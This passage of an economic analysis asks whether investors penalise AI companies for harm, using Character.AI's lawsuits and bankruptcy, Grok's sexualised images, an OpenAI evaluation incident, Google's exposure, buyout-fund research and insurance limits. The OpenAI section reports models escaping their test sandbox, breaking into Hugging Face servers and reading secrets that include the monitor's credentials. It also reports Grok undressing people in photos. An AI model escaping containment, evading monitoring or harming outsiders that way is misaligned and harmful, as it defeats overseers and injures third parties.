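| Character.AI | Teenage users and their families | Ended open-ended chats for under-18s | Legal bills and a settlement | Bankruptcy in October 2026 |
| xAI | People whose photographs users altered | Restricted image editing | Temporary bans and investigations | $20 billion round, then a sale at $250 billion |
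| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Paused some training and added monitoring | About 20% more computing for monitored work | $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion |
| Google | The same families as in the Character.AI case | Denied responsibility for the app | A settlement | Value roughly doubled in 15 months |

### Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long, intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That August, Google struck a $2.7 billion deal to hire the startup's founders and license its technology. Part of the money reportedly bought out Character.AI's investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, which had led a $150 million round at a $1 billion valuation in 2023.

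*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google weeks after the founders left, and later settled. If the reports about the buyout are right, the venture investors were paid after Setzer's death but before the first lawsuit over it.

Other families sued too. A Texas mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that she had sued over harm to her autistic son. In October 2025, about a year after Garcia's suit, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025)). Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026, becoming the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With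 First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)).

Customers hardly reacted. Character.ai's monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, nine months after the ban took effect and two months before the company filed for bankruptcy. It was then losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Rijo (2026), who read the chief executive's sworn declaration, reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away.

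The company also admitted that its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) support this. From January to August 2026, the company spent an average of $7.0 million a month on computing and $2.5 million on staff. Those two costs alone exceeded its best month's revenue by about $4 million, so getting rid of the lawsuits would not have made it profitable.

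Many AI companies survive despite losing money because investors cover the losses. At its old valuation of $1 billion, Character.AI could have paid for another year by selling about a tenth of its equity. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that the company looked for new capital or a buyer in 2025. The lawsuits probably made that search harder.

Investors had reasons besides the lawsuits to avoid Character.AI. Its founders had left, and it had stopped developing its own models. PYMNTS counts at least six deals since early 2024 in which a large company hired a startup's leaders, and says the remaining businesses often struggled. Character.AI might have failed to raise money even if no one had sued it. The case fits the prediction, but we can't tell from it how much of the damage came from the harm to children.

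Users may now lose their privacy as well. The company put its app up for auction along with private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The $10 million opening bid did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). In October, 40 attorneys general jointly asked the court to protect children in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026), and in November, 42 opposed the proposed terms.

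The winning bid for Character.ai's app and ongoing business was $24.7 million in cash, and Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge still has to approve the sales. The two bids total less than a third of what investors put in during the 2023 round alone.

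A company that expects to keep its customers has a strong reason not to sell children's conversations to a stranger, but a bankrupt company has no future sales to protect and has to raise money for its creditors.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and it often did so. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

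Most of the people in the pictures had no contract with xAI. They could see the harm at once and knew which company's model had caused it, but they had no subscription to cancel. Nearly all the harm fell under D, as defined earlier.

xAI, which owned X, first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. That made the tool harder to use anonymously, but it also turned it into something people had to pay for. Days later, after more criticism, X said it would stop everyone from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations.

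On 6 January 2026, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than it had sought. In early February, SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion.

Neither event reliably shows how investors felt about the scandal. Those in the January round had probably agreed to its terms before the scandal broke, although they still went ahead with the investment. Elon Musk controlled both companies in the February deal, so the price wasn't negotiated at arm's length. After that deal, xAI was part of SpaceX's much larger business, which hid any effect of the scandal on xAI's value.

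The very public harm that Grok's images did to outsiders did not stop xAI from raising money. xAI changed Grok after pressure from governments and the public. The images themselves did not threaten the company's growth in the way that the prospect of losing access to whole countries did.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had early warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May 2026, an internal team saw that models in a security test were reaching the open internet from the closed environment meant to contain them. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) takes these details from OpenAI's technical report.

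The models then broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its working servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Hugging Face reported an intrusion in mid-July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the incident the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models so far, and attributes it mainly to a research model it had never released.

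The order of events fits the prediction. OpenAI let the test run while the escape was internal and had no known victim. After another company reported a break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training and began paying for costly monitoring. But staff on duty made the decision in June, and nothing suggests that they were thinking about investors. They may have misjudged an unfamiliar alert.

One finding is harder to explain by financial incentives. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment, which made them worse at following instructions. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to fix the fault well before July. Developers can miss dangers even when it is in their financial interest to remove them.

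OpenAI's valuation still rose by almost half between March and November. Investors might have been unconcerned because the potential compensation was small relative to the company's value. Hugging Face was worth $4.5 billion when it raised money in 2023. If OpenAI had destroyed Hugging Face and paid that whole amount in compensation, the payment would have been less than 0.4% of OpenAI's November valuation. OpenAI could have been hurt much more if business customers had decided that its models were unsafe to connect to their own systems.

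### Google, a listed defendant in the same lawsuits

Google faced many of the same claims as Character.AI. The mother who testified to the Senate argued that Google had knowingly helped develop the app and still held rights to its technology. Google said the two companies were unrelated and that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's models.

This is the most useful comparison of the four because the alleged harm was the same for both defendants. If each had paid $100 million to end the lawsuits, the payment would have been a tenth of Character.AI's last known valuation before the Google deal, but only about 0.005% of Alphabet's roughly $2 trillion value when Garcia sued. By January 2026 Alphabet was worth about $4 trillion.

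In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% in a day, losing about $100 billion in market value. The mistake hurt no one, but it came just as Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, and investors feared for Google's main business.

The contrast is imperfect because Google had a weaker connection to Character.AI's app than to its own chatbot, and many other things affected Alphabet's share price between 2024 and 2026. Still, a large listed company absorbed claims that a small startup's potential investors could not ignore, which suggests that a company's size and the threat to its growth matter more than whether venture funds own it.

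All four cases became public, so they cannot be used to test the last part of the prediction. If a model helped someone commit fraud and the victim never learned of it, there would be no lawsuit and no funding round to compare. The cases also differ in too many other ways for anyone to rank investors' reactions by the severity of the harm.

### Whether a venture fund's own backers punish it

Investors answer to their limited partners, who could refuse to put money into the next fund. *ESG Incidents and Fundraising in Private Equity* (Duevski, Rastogi and Yao, 2024) looks for such refusals among buyout funds in North America and Europe. It combines fund records with a database of news reports and official documents about environmental, social and governance problems at companies.

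One example is GardaWorld, a Canadian security contractor that the buyout firm BC Partners had bought into. In 2021 a BBC investigation reported allegations of sexual abuse and poor care at a US centre for migrant children that GardaWorld was hired to run. The database recorded this as a social incident at a company in BC Partners' fund.

Duevski and colleagues compared funds that had an above-median number of environmental and social incidents with funds that had none. Managers of the high-incident funds were about 30% less likely to raise a successor fund in any given year, and the successors they did raise were 9% to 12% smaller. The comparison controls for the fund's performance, size and industries, among other things.

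Most of the shortfall came from limited partners who had invested with the same firm before. They were more likely to leave if they were based in Europe or in US states that vote Democratic, or if they were listed companies. The researchers found no significant link between incidents and a fund's returns, so these partners don't seem to have left because of poor performance. They may have disliked the incidents, or feared criticism from their own members and regulators. Some may also have expected losses too far in the future for the data to show.

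The penalty seems to have changed firms' behaviour. Those with incidents hired more people with environmental or social expertise, and their next funds had fewer incidents. But firms that have just been in the news may improve for other reasons, and an unusually bad run would tend to be followed by a more normal one anyway.

Governance incidents, such as corruption, had no similar effect. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that venture firms raised less money after fraud at companies they had taken public, though fraud at a newly listed company costs shareholders money more directly than many governance incidents do.

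Venture managers probably face a weaker version of this penalty. A buyout fund usually owns most of a company, so its limited partners can hold it responsible for what the company does, while a venture fund with a 12.8% stake can blame the founders. Startups are also smaller and get less press, at least until they become famous. The penalty was smallest for the buyout firms with the best reputations, which investors are reluctant to lose access to. The same is likely true of the venture firms that get into the most sought-after AI deals. Even founders accused of fraud seem to have little trouble finding new backers.

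The size of the penalty also matters. In the earlier example, the managers of a $100 million fund expected $87 million in carried interest if their companies were fast and $16 million if they were careful. Suppose the fast strategy caused incidents that made the next fund 10% smaller. The managers would lose about $2 million in fees and, if they ran that fund the same way, about $9 million in expected carried interest. That $11 million loss would not persuade them to choose the careful strategy, which would reduce their expected carried interest from the current fund by $71 million.

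No comparable study of venture funds and harm from AI seems to exist. Such a study would have to wait until the venture firms that backed today's developers had tried to raise several more funds. Also, Character.AI's best-known investors were paid before most of their limited partners could have heard about the problem.

### Losses that nobody can insure

Insurance can make a company pay for the risks it creates before anyone is hurt. Suppose a developer has a policy that covers $1 billion of damage to others, and its insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount. The premium must be at least $10 million a year. If better testing halves that chance, the insurer can charge $5 million less, so the developer has a reason to spend up to $5 million a year on the tests, even if its owner plans to sell next year.

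This works only for losses that insurers can cover. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to pay for a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, had roughly $700 billion to $800 billion in capital worldwide in 2025, and they also need it for hurricanes, earthquakes and all the other losses they cover.

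Above the insurance limit, the owners bear further losses only up to the value of the company. Anthropic was worth $1.42 trillion on 30 November 2026. If an accident would destroy the whole company, the invented accident curve used earlier implies that its owners would choose to spend about $376 million on safety, whether the accident cost outsiders $5 trillion or $50 trillion. If everyone's losses were counted, the best amount would be about $800 million for the $5 trillion accident and $2.3 billion for the $50 trillion one.

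The prospectus goes further and says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought the shares after reading this, but they may still have believed it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. An investor choosing between Anthropic and a supermarket chain should multiply the expected payoff from each by 0.9, which doesn't change how the two compare. Selling Anthropic's shares offers no protection against extinction, and a trader who bet on extinction could never collect. Unless shareholders think their own money changes the odds, a share price can't give a company an incentive to reduce a danger that would also destroy every other investment.

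Nuclear power companies also face accidents too large for ordinary insurance. In the United States, each operator buys private insurance and must help pay if an accident at any reactor exceeds that coverage, up to a combined total of about $16 billion. This gives operators a financial reason to watch each other's safety. Federal law limits what they owe beyond the pool, so the largest losses would fall on the public unless Congress chose to pay for them.
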